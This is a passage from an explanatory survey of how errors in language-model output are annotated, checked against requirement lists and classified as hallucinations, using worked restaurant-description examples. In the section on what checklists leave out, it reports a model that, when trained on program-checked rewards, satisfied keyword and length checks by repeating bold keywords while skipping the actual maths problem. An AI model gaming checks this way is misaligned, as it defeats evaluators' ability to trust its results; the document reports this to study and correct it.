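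The same problem arises when a whole output is in the wrong form. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, examined a 2025 competition in which systems had to translate English into Egyptian Arabic. They estimated that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Because no single word was the mistake, human raters and four model judges were told to give such translations a score of zero. The human raters consistently did, but the model judges gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

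Omissions are less of a problem, because MQM and the consensus taxonomy both let raters mark the missing content in the input. This works well for a record with three fields but is much harder with a long document, especially if the output is supposed to convey only part of it. Kasner and colleagues consider span annotation poorly suited to omissions and overall style, and recommend combining it with other methods.

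### How far people agree on the marks

Raters have to agree on more in span annotation than when giving a rating, because they must notice the same error, mark roughly the same words and choose the same label. To measure agreement, researchers treat one rater's marks as the correct answer and calculate an F1 score for another's, where 1 means all the marks match and 0 means none do.

Almaghout and colleagues did this for MQM annotations from a 2023 translation competition, using three independent rounds of human marks and four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. In the first row of the table, two marks match if they share at least one character, whatever their labels. The category rows also require the same label. The last row measures agreement on which segments have no errors.

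| What has to match | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Non-translation | 0.17 | 0 |
| No errors | 0.10 | 0–0.15 |

Even on the most lenient measure, raters matched only about half of each other's marks. Agreement on additions was lower, at 0.26, so a count of invented content from a single rater isn't very reliable. Some of the low scores reflect rare categories and long segments. In a translation several paragraphs long, one rater may note a slight awkwardness that another ignores, which helps explain why raters so rarely agreed that a segment had no errors.

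Agreement on spans was no better with Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme in which raters mark errors and their severity but don't choose categories. On data from 2025, people reached 0.45 when any overlap counted, and the same four models reached 0.30 or 0.31. The two schemes aren't directly comparable because the texts and languages were different.

The models also had trouble giving the position of each error. At least 80% of the time, the position didn't match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

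#### Checking whether the marks are right

Two annotators can disagree because one of them is wrong, or because each has found a real error that the other missed. Someone has to check their marks to find out which.

Kasner and colleagues checked 216 annotations by six models, half on descriptions of data and half on propaganda techniques in news articles, and judged 49.5% correct. They also checked 108 annotations of the data descriptions by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and judged 45.3% correct. In another 17 of the 108, the worker had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category, and in 31 the annotation was incorrect. The comparison is rough, because the human sample didn't include the propaganda task and only one person checked each annotation. Still, it gives little reason to treat crowd workers' annotations as the correct answer when testing a model.

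The model annotations that were judged correct overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% if the category didn't have to match. Models and people evidently found different errors, so low agreement partly reflects missed errors. Combining several annotators' marks could catch more of them.

Annotating 1,000 data descriptions cost about $500 with crowd workers but only $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model. Detailed guidelines helped models annotate better. Without them, Llama 3.3's F1 score fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

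Crowd workers' annotations can be worse when the source is long. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers compared hotel descriptions with one-line highlights that a language model had written from them. Only 24% of the workers passed attention checks that contained obvious errors, such as Hudson River views in the highlight for a hotel in Dubai. Experts then reviewed 60 of the spans the workers had marked and found no error in 32.

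Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, yet agreement was slightly higher for them (0.34 for any overlap, compared with 0.28 for shorter ones). People can agree on wrong marks, so high agreement alone doesn't show that annotations are accurate.

The workers earned a bonus for passing the checks, and the researchers had run three pilot studies, so better pay or clearer instructions alone might not be enough. Professional raters could mark the errors instead, or a model could suggest marks for a person to correct. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which raters given these suggestions marked 1.6 spans per segment, compared with 0.5 without them, and were more consistent. Some of that consistency may come from raters accepting the same suggestions, so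 it would be worth checking the marks for accuracy too.

### Fixed lists and lists built from observed errors

Anyone who writes a list of categories in advance has to guess which errors will occur. Thomson and Reiter's 2020 method for checking computer-written basketball reports had six categories: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error, not checkable and other. E would probably count as an incorrect word and D as not checkable. Scarecrow, a 2021 framework by Dou and colleagues, had ten categories for text that continued a news passage. They included grammar, redundancy and "off-prompt" text, and some, such as technical jargon, concerned the reader's experience. Both lists reflected the systems and tasks of their time. Kasner and colleagues and Schmidtová and colleagues later used versions of the label for claims that raters can't check.

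*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) builds its categories from the errors themselves. In its method, ErrorMap, a language model receives a wrong answer, the question and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It identifies what a correct solution needs, finds the first major error in the wrong answer and describes that error in a short phrase. A model then groups these phrases into categories, revises the categories as it reads more batches and assigns each error to one category.

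This method produced ErrorAtlas from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. ErrorAtlas lists 17 categories of error in order of frequency. Those most relevant to generated text are listed below.

| Rank | Category | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Missing required element | Constraint violation |
| 5 | Specification misinterpretation | Constraint violation |
| 6 | Output formatting error | Invalidity or constraint violation |
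| 7 | Irrelevant or extraneous content | Invented content or constraint violation |
| 11 | Factual error | Invented content, in some cases |

The first category is logical reasoning errors, and the third is computation errors. No category covers grammar. Models may still make grammatical errors that ErrorMap misses, because it examines only answers that a benchmark has marked wrong, and an ungrammatical answer to a maths problem can still be right.

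Building a list from errors can reveal failures that researchers have neglected. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that missing elements were common but that few earlier studies discussed them. However, the list depends on the data. When they applied ErrorMap to a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it produced only five categories. Teams that each build their own list can't compare their counts, so the researchers also published ErrorAtlas, a fixed list.

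ErrorMap's categories also have no equivalent of the repair test. C is clearly a missing required element, but E could be an incorrect identification, which covers mislabelled attributes, or a factual error. D could be extraneous content or a factual error, since factual errors include fabricated information. F would get only one label, because ErrorMap records only the first major error. That rule makes sense for a chain of reasoning, where one mistake leads to others, but F's two inventions are independent.

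The researchers report that the list covered 95.2% of the errors and that its labels were 92% accurate. But the accuracy test was easy, because a model only had to pick the better fit between the assigned category and a randomly chosen one. It would rarely have had to choose between two plausible labels, which is the difficulty with E.

### Errors that recent models still make

ErrorAtlas suggests that missing required elements are still among the most common failures. All of the models it compared on the same benchmark tended to leave out required content. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, from early 2025, did so most often but made the fewest formatting errors. Misread instructions were also common across the full set of models. The models named in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking of error categories may have changed since.

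The Arabic translations show that systems from 2025 could also break a basic requirement in most of their outputs, at least for one language pair. Low error counts can be misleading, because a model can avoid mistakes by saying less. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) therefore measured both how many errors each description had and how much of the input it covered. Qwen3-32B trained on the E2E restaurant descriptions had competitive error counts in some of the simpler domains, but it covered substantially less of the data than when it was trained on a broader dataset.

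Invented content is harder to rank. In the hotel study, workers marked 20% of highlights for information that they couldn't find in the description, 19% for misleading information and 7% for incorrect information. Experts found that more than half of the marks they checked were wrong, so the true rates are probably much lower.

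## Checking the output against a list of requirements

Span annotation has no good way to record that F is two words over the limit. A simpler way to find this fault is to turn the prompt into a list of yes/no checks, one of which is to count the words. For The Mill, the instruction gives five:

1. Is the output one sentence?
2. Does it have at most 12 words?
3. Does it give the name, The Mill?
4. Does it say that the food is Italian?
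5. Does it say that the price is moderate?

Each question is easy to answer, and raters will rarely disagree about whether a sentence has more than 12 words. A program can run some of the checks on thousands of outputs with almost no compute. A failed check also shows which instruction the model missed, so if the last check fails repeatedly, a developer knows that the model is leaving out prices.

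| Output | One sentence | At most 12 words | Name | Food | Price | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| B ("moderately price") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| C (no price) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| D ("by the river") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| E ("French") | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| F (river and families, 14 words) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

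The table shows why C and F each fail one of the five checks. E's mistake counts only once because the list has no check for additions, which would penalize "French" a second time. But B and D get full marks because the list has no check for grammar or locations, which the instruction didn't mention.

### Checks that a program can run

For *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues built the benchmark IFEval entirely from requirements that a short program can check. They chose 25 types of requirement, including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an exact closing phrase and a ban on commas. They added one to three of these to ordinary requests, such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts.

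Even simple checks can reject a correct response. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type can make an exact text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. Strict matching tests the response as it stands. Loose matching tests the original and seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and the response passes if any version does. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correctly formatted data. It fails strict matching but passes loose matching.

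Loose matching can also pass responses that should fail. If F had a line break after "restaurant", removing its last line would leave only eight words, and F would pass the length check. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the loose score only to complement the strict one.

Programs are less reliable for checking content. A search for "moderate" would find the price in A but miss it in "a mid-priced Italian restaurant", and a search for "Italian" would accept "The Mill does not serve Italian food". A person or a model judge is better suited to the last three checks on the list. Some instructions can't be checked from the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the output doesn't show whether a model obeyed an instruction to read each file individually.

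### Scoring by instruction or by prompt

The same answers can produce very different scores depending on whether the score counts instructions or whole prompts. The six outputs pass 27 of their 30 checks, so the score per instruction is 90%. Only A, B and D pass all five checks, so the score per prompt is 50%. In the IFEval results, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 83.6% of instructions but met every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. For Google's smaller PaLM 2 S, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

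The score per instruction is more useful for finding weaknesses, while the score per prompt is closer to what users care about, since they usually want everything they asked for. The gap between the two scores widens as prompts include more requirements. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them in 59% of prompts with five requirements and 35% of prompts with ten.

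IFEval covers only requirements that a program can check. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any requirement that someone can phrase as a yes/no question. It contains 500 instructions, split into 2,250 questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. This instruction becomes eight questions. One is whether each review is one sentence long, and the answer is "no" if even one review has two sentences. Another is whether the summary captures the overall sentiment.

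The score is the share of requirements met:

*share of requirements met = number of "yes" answers / number of questions*

Qin and colleagues call this the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. The ratio pools the questions from all the instructions, so an instruction with eight questions counts four times as much as one with two.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the yes/no questions made raters more consistent by having three experts judge responses from five models to 50 of the instructions. The experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and then answered the questions. For each pair of models, the researchers worked out which one each expert had rated higher, and they measured agreement with kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.53 with the questions and 0.28 with the overall scores. Some of the improvement may have come from the experts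 having already read the responses before they answered the questions, but the difference is large.

The questions also made it practical to use a model as the judge. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time and cost $19.40, while crowd workers matched it 84% of the time and cost $187.50. The experts cost an estimated $1,416.

### Newer benchmarks and current scores

IFEval is no longer hard enough to tell good models apart. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models score above 80% on it, including some very small ones. The paper argues that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of requirement, so a high score doesn't show that a model can follow unfamiliar instructions. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Models such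 as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially scored below 50% on IFBench, but the best score has since risen to 83.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*.

Newer benchmarks combine more requirements and spread them across a conversation. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 expert-written conversations, each with up to 20 criteria. A response passes only if a model judge decides that it meets every criterion. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model had already failed, so its scores probably understate how well models follow everyday instructions.

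*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. Programs checked requirements about form, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and three language models judged most of the requirements about meaning, such as keeping to a persona. The paper included only tasks where a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts, so impossible tasks don't explain the low scores.

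| Benchmark | Requirements | Best model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Form and wording | Grok 4.3 | 83.3% |
| AdvancedIF | Expert-written criteria | GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| ComplexIF, first set | Form | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% |
| ComplexIF, second set | Meaning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5% |
| ComplexConstraints | Interdependent requirements from professional work | GPT-6 Astra | 70.8% |

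The last row comes from *Benchmarks*, a leaderboard run by the training data supplier Surge AI. Only this row covers the newest generation of models. The top scores are close, with Gemini 4 Argon at 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.2%.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the second ComplexIF set may be partly due to how the set was built and judged. The model wrote the tasks and their criteria, supplied the successful attempts used to decide which tasks to keep, and was one of the three judges. It was also the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models.

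In the ComplexIF results, small failure rates add up quickly. In the second set, models met 90.6% of individual requirements but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of whole tasks, which had 6.8 requirements on average. In the first set, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 12.5% with three. Models met requirements from the start of the conversation as often as those from the end, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failures. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it larger, and raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

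### Parsing, schemas and compiling

When a program will read a model's output, the output has to be in a form the program can use. One widely used form is JSON, which stores data as pairs of names and values inside brackets. Developers commonly run two checks on JSON output.

The first requirement is that the output parses, meaning that a program can read it as JSON. An output with a missing bracket fails this check and counts as invalid.

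The JSON data is also checked against a schema, which describes the fields it must have and the values each can take. If the schema allows only "cheap", "moderate" or "high" as a price, "reasonable" fails, even though the JSON is well formed. When the prompt specifies the schema, this failure is a constraint violation.

Suppose a guidebook's schema requires a name, a food, a price, an area and an audience, all as text. Given the record for The Mill, a model returns this:

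```
{"name": "The Mill", "food": "Italian", "price": "moderate",
 "area": "riverside", "audience": "families"}
```

The output parses and matches the schema, but the model invented the area and the audience. The schema may have contributed to this by requiring fields that the record doesn't have. Allowing empty values would at least give the model a correct way to fill them in.

Compiling is a similar check for code. A compiler confirms that the code follows the language's rules and, in some languages, uses the right types of data. The text above is also a valid Python expression, so it would compile with the same two inventions, and a function that returned "riverside" for every restaurant would compile too.

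Because the source here is also a record, a program could compare the two field by field and report that "riverside" has no match. This is much harder when the source is a long document, since the program would first have to extract the information from it.

### Who writes the checks

Somebody has to turn the prompt into questions. For InFoBench, one expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and another checked them. For AdvancedIF, the person who wrote the prompt also wrote its criteria, which reduces the risk that the criteria misrepresent what the writer wanted. Both methods are slow, and a company with hundreds of prompts that change every week may not have time for either.

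In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) used a model to write criteria for checking outputs. They produced 12,623 criteria for 2,087 prompts that developers had shared in a public collection, about six per prompt. Developers can turn such criteria into automatic checks that run on every output, and rerun the model if a check fails.

GPT-4o wrote a first list of criteria for each prompt, guided by six categories from an earlier study of 51 developers: structured output, multiple choice, length, meaning, style and preventing hallucination. These lists weren't accurate enough, and in a sample of 20, reviewers had to add an average of 1.35 criteria per list and remove 1.1. Vir and colleagues then had GPT-4o add missing criteria and delete any that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. Afterward, reviewers of 200 lists added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per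 list and removed fewer than 0.2.

Those figures may be too favorable, because a reviewer who is given a finished list can easily overlook what isn't on it. In addition, the reviewers were researchers, not the developers who wrote the prompts. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that working out the criteria with the developers would be better.

One of their examples is a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. They consider the limit of five a good criterion because the prompt states it and it is easy to measure. They also accept a ban on repetition, which the prompt only implies. They reject "specific and not overly broad" because it is too vague, and a requirement for correct grammar and spelling because it isn't particular to the task. By that standard, nobody would add a check that B could fail.

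### Vague and dependent requirements

Splitting a vague instruction into questions doesn't make it precise. One InFoBench task is to write a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions used to check the output is whether the questionnaire is "helpful". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to agree on what that means. A developer could replace this question with narrower ones, such as whether the questionnaire covers the room, the staff and the food, but a questionnaire could cover all three and still be tedious to fill in.

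Model judges disagree about such requirements too. Any two of the three ComplexIF judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items, but about 90% of items passed whichever judge assessed them, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53 to 0.64. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but the choice of judge shifted a model's score by about 7 points on average, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

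Vague criteria can also overlap. One of the models that Vir and colleagues trained to write checks produced both "Output must avoid any ambiguity or confusion" and "Output must use clear and unambiguous language". A confusing response would fail both and lose two points for one fault.

Dependent requirements cause similar double counting. Three of the eight questions about the hotel reviews ask whether there is a summary, whether it has two sentences and whether it captures the main points. A response with no summary fails all three, so one omission counts as much as three unrelated mistakes. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) addresses this by recording which questions depend on which and using those dependencies to combine the answers.

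Other requirements apply only under certain conditions. Surge AI gives the example of a company that automatically refunds customers whose balance is below a threshold, unless their fraud score is too high. "Does the reply offer a refund?" is the right question for only some of these customers, so whoever writes the check has to work out the correct decision for each case.

Some requirements apply only to part of a text. *LIFT* (2026) tests these along with requirements about content, which benchmarks built on program checks often leave out. Requirements can also be nested inside one another. In *IFHierBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every requirement in 78.7% of prompts with the least nesting but only 22.7% of those with the most. The share of individual requirements met also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%, so a larger number of requirements per prompt probably doesn't fully explain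 the drop.

### What the list leaves out

A list of requirements can omit the task itself. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by rewarding them whenever a program confirmed that they had met a requirement. One prompt posed a maths problem about a flower shop and also required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. None of the program's checks covered the maths problem, and the model responded by repeating the keywords in bold.

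Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding responses that a separate model rated highly overall. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested another training method. Its responses won 78.1% of comparisons with responses from models trained on program checks, counting ties as half a win. Evaluators can also add requirements that the prompt doesn't state. In *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, a response scores zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it follows every explicit instruction. The repeated keywords would score zero under that rule, but D would still pass.

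D is a harder case because it meets every requirement in the prompt but adds an invented detail. A developer who had seen the river could add a check that the sentence mentions no location, but the next output might invent a terrace or a famous chef. No list of forbidden details can cover everything a model might make up. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't invent content, and some of the benchmarks exclude invented content by design. Qin and colleagues didn't assess truthfulness, and He and colleagues avoided prompts that overlapped with factuality.

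A benchmark of legal work had the same gap. In the original version of Harvey LAB-AA, a model got credit for a task only if it met every criterion on the task's list. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 led at launch, with credit on 14.2% of tasks. Harvey, the legal AI company whose tasks the benchmark uses, found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also compares each document with the task's source material, and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

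The equivalent for The Mill would be to add the yes/no question about additions as a sixth check, which D would fail. Some prompts already rule out additions. In the one about the financial table, the summary "should only be based on the information presented in the table". If the instruction for The Mill also limited the output to information in the record, "by the river" would be both invented content and a constraint violation.

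## Does breaking an instruction count as hallucination?

Suppose a user asks a language model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies in English that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and well written, but it isn't a translation. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate a type of hallucination. Other researchers would say only that the model didn't follow the instruction.

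The disagreement affects what a reported hallucination rate means. A model that often ignores word limits but never invents anything could have a high rate under a broad definition and zero under a narrow one.

### The broad view

Huang and colleagues argue that defining hallucination relative to a source text no longer suits models that people use for all kinds of tasks and expect to follow directions. They distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instruction, the context the user supplied, or another part of the same output. Only unintentional departures from harmless instructions count, so a refusal to help with something dangerous isn't a hallucination.

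Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, expanded this scheme into 11 types and trained models to detect them.

| What the output conflicts with | Type | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | It performs a different task |
| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | It breaks a requirement such as format, length or tone |
| Input | Contradiction with input content | It conflicts with the supplied material |
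| Input | Baseless information | It adds unsupported content when the task doesn't allow any |
| Input | Information omission | It leaves out content that the task requires |
| Itself | Contradiction within output content | Its statements conflict or its reasoning is flawed |
| Itself | Structural incoherence | It is repetitive, disjointed or incomplete |
| Facts | Factual recall error | It gets a single fact wrong |
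| Facts | Factual inference error | It confuses or misinterprets several facts |
| Facts | Fabricated entity | It mentions something that doesn't exist |
| Facts | Fictional attribution | It makes up claims about something real |

The list includes constraint violation, omission and invented content. Xu and colleagues illustrate omission and invented content with a request to correct the spelling and grammar of a sentence about a dog barking at its foe. A correction that drops the foe has an omission, and one that adds a squirrel on a nearby branch contains baseless information.

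In the restaurant example, D has baseless information and E contradicts the input. C has an omission, which also breaks the task requirement to mention every field. F has baseless information and breaks the length requirement. B doesn't clearly fit any of the types, because structural incoherence covers repetition and unfinished text but not ordinary grammatical errors.

#### Intent hallucination

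*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for responses that ignore or misread part of a query. Some of the 20,068 queries in its benchmark, FaithQA, set several conditions to test whether a model omits one. For example, when asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, OpenAI's GPT-4o included Magellan, who was Portuguese.

The other queries refer to material that is missing, such as a request to compare three articles when the prompt contains only two. A good response would point out that the third is missing, but some responses invented it. These cases are a good argument for the broad view, because misreading the request and making up content are part of the same mistake.

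Hao and colleagues score responses with the Constraint Score. A language model first splits the query into constraints and sorts them by importance. Mandatory constraints, which cover the subject, action, place and time, have a weight of 3, important ones, such as quantities, have 2, and optional ones have 1. A model judge then checks whether the response meets each constraint.

*Constraint Score = 10 × weight of the constraints met / weight of all the constraints*

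For The Mill, suppose the three fields are mandatory and the one-sentence and 12-word rules are important, so the total weight is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. C and E each get one field wrong, so they score 10 × 10/13, or about 7.7. F breaks only the word limit and scores 10 × 11/13, or about 8.5. D meets every constraint and scores 10 despite its invented river.

Apart from the weights, Hao and colleagues' measure of hallucination is the same calculation as the share of requirements met in InFoBench, which Qin and colleagues used to measure instruction following.

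Hao and colleagues compared the Constraint Score with human scores for 1,000 responses. Its mean squared error was 0.50, compared with 4.72 for a model judge that gave a single overall score. However, the human raters also judged each constraint and calculated a Constraint Score, so the comparison favored that method.

FaithQA shows that checking facts isn't enough to catch answers that fail to meet a query's conditions. When Meta's Llama 3 8B gave such an answer, it was factually accurate 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the topic and difficulty. For GPT-4o, the range was 30% to 64%. This is a good reason to check whether responses meet the conditions, but it doesn't settle whether to call the failures hallucinations.

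### The narrow view

Other researchers use "hallucination" only for unsupported or false content, or don't use the term at all. Huidrom and Belz label content errors as omissions, additions and substitutions, and use a repair test to tell them apart without referring to hallucination.

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) labels ignored instructions separately from misused context. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote for three difficult tasks. The models made their errors naturally while attempting the tasks. Experts labelled each response for faulty reasoning, failure to follow instructions, unfaithfulness to the supplied context, and factual errors from the model's own knowledge. A response could have several labels.

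In one task, the models had to check every piece of information in a claim against a supplied text.

| Model | Didn't follow instructions | Wasn't faithful to the context | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.4% | 45.6% | 80.6% |

The models misused the context about equally often, but Llama 2 failed to follow instructions nearly eight times as often as GPT-4. A single hallucination rate that combined both errors would not show which one differed between the models.

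The labels can still overlap. Kamoi and colleagues count ignoring part of the context as a lack of faithfulness, so C could get both that label and the one for instructions. If the prompt tells the model to use only the supplied context, they also count any use of outside knowledge as a lack of faithfulness, even though it breaks an instruction. Annotators tested on a sample had an average F1 score of 95.7 out of 100, but this measured whether they could spot a response with an error, not whether they chose the same label for it.

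*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* also excludes ignored instructions. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false according to a reference, such as a document, a database or a web page. Evaluators have to state the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority if two conflict. They then classify each claim as true, false or unknown, and only false claims are hallucinations.

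One of its examples is a model that controls a web browser and has to click "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Trying to click "Submit" is a hallucination, because the model assumes a button that isn't there. If the model has a correct picture of the page but ignores the goal, that is an instruction-following error.

Under this definition, "by the river" in D would be unknown, because the record doesn't include The Mill's location. Only E would definitely be a hallucination. D and F would count too if the evaluator treated anything missing from the record as false.

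### Contradicting the source or adding to it

Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "French" does in E. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, such as "by the river" in D. Someone with the record can see that E is wrong, but would need another source to find out whether The Mill is by a river.

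*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) uses a record for a cheap Italian restaurant to show that the distinction doesn't cover omissions. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "a veggie restaurant" are both extrinsic hallucinations, although only the second omits the cuisine and price. An earlier scheme by Dušek and Kasner includes omissions, but it gives "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" the same labels, although only the second contradicts the record.

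Van Deemter combines the two schemes by asking whether the output follows from the record, whether the record follows from the output, and whether the two contradict each other.

| Output follows from record? | Record follows from output? | Contradiction? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Match | A |
| Yes | No | No | Output says too little | C |
| No | Yes | No | Output says too much | D, F |
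| No | No | No | Neither follows from the other | "The Mill is a riverside restaurant." |
| No | No | Yes | Contradiction | E |

This works well for The Mill, where the sentence should convey the whole record. For a summary, which is supposed to leave things out, the second question would need changing. The method also doesn't measure how much an output adds, so D and F get the same result. F's extra words break the length limit, but that doesn't affect what follows from the record, so constraint violations like this need a separate check.

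The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since acquired other meanings. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt, including content that the prompt doesn't support, and "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. The record neither supports nor contradicts "by the river", which made it extrinsic under the older definition but could make it intrinsic under the newer one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the newer split to choose its benchmarks. Rates of extrinsic hallucination are therefore comparable across papers only if the papers use the same definition.

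### Disagreeing with the source or with the world

An output can be true and still conflict with its source. Bang and colleagues give an example in which a document says that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt.

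In December 2024, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This is wrong, but Bang and colleagues don't consider it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Huang and colleagues, however, include outdated answers in their discussion of hallucination.

Bang and colleagues' definition is harder to apply, because evaluators usually can't search a model's training data. HalluLens therefore uses questions based on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it.

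#### When the addition is true

If The Mill really is by a river, D is accurate but still contains invented content.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much true extra details affect hallucination labels. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. If the reference is only a name, an answer with the right name and a correct date contains a claim that the reference doesn't support.

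An annotator labelled 900 answers from three models for factual correctness. An answer counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two had high chance-corrected agreement (0.81). Seven model judges then labelled the answers, first when prompted to check for support from the reference and then when prompted to check for factual correctness.

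Changing the prompt made a large difference to some judges. The annotator considered 147 of Mistral-7B's answers correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of these as hallucinations with the first prompt, but only 40 with the second. Its chance-corrected agreement with the annotator rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.69 with the first prompt and 0.71 with the second. Capable models can therefore interpret the same criterion very differently.

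The judges' labels under the first prompt weren't necessarily mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues point out that support from the source is often the right criterion for summaries and other tasks based on supplied evidence. It becomes a problem when a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness but its labels measure support from the reference.

Some additions are hard to call true or false. Van Deemter describes a pilot study of commercial advertisements in which annotators were supposed to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Annotators might also overlook "Loved by families" in F, but probably not "by the river", because anyone can check it on a map.

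### Counting hallucinations in the six outputs

The number of hallucinations in the restaurant example depends on the definition. The broadest definition below counts any departure from the instruction or the record as a hallucination.

| Output | Additions only | Additions and contradictions | Any departure from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | No | No | No |
| B ("moderately price") | No | No | No |
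| C (no price) | No | No | Yes |
| D ("by the river") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E ("French") | No | Yes | Yes |
| F (river and families, 14 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A paper could therefore report a hallucination rate of 33%, 50% or 67% for the same six sentences. If a second paper reported 40% for another model, readers couldn't tell which model was better without knowing both definitions.

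Adding "use only the record" to the prompt would also make D's river a constraint violation but would not change any of the totals. The river would probably still count as baseless information under Xu and colleagues' definitions, and Kamoi and colleagues would label it a lack of faithfulness to the context. A checklist based on the prompt's instructions would record a constraint violation.

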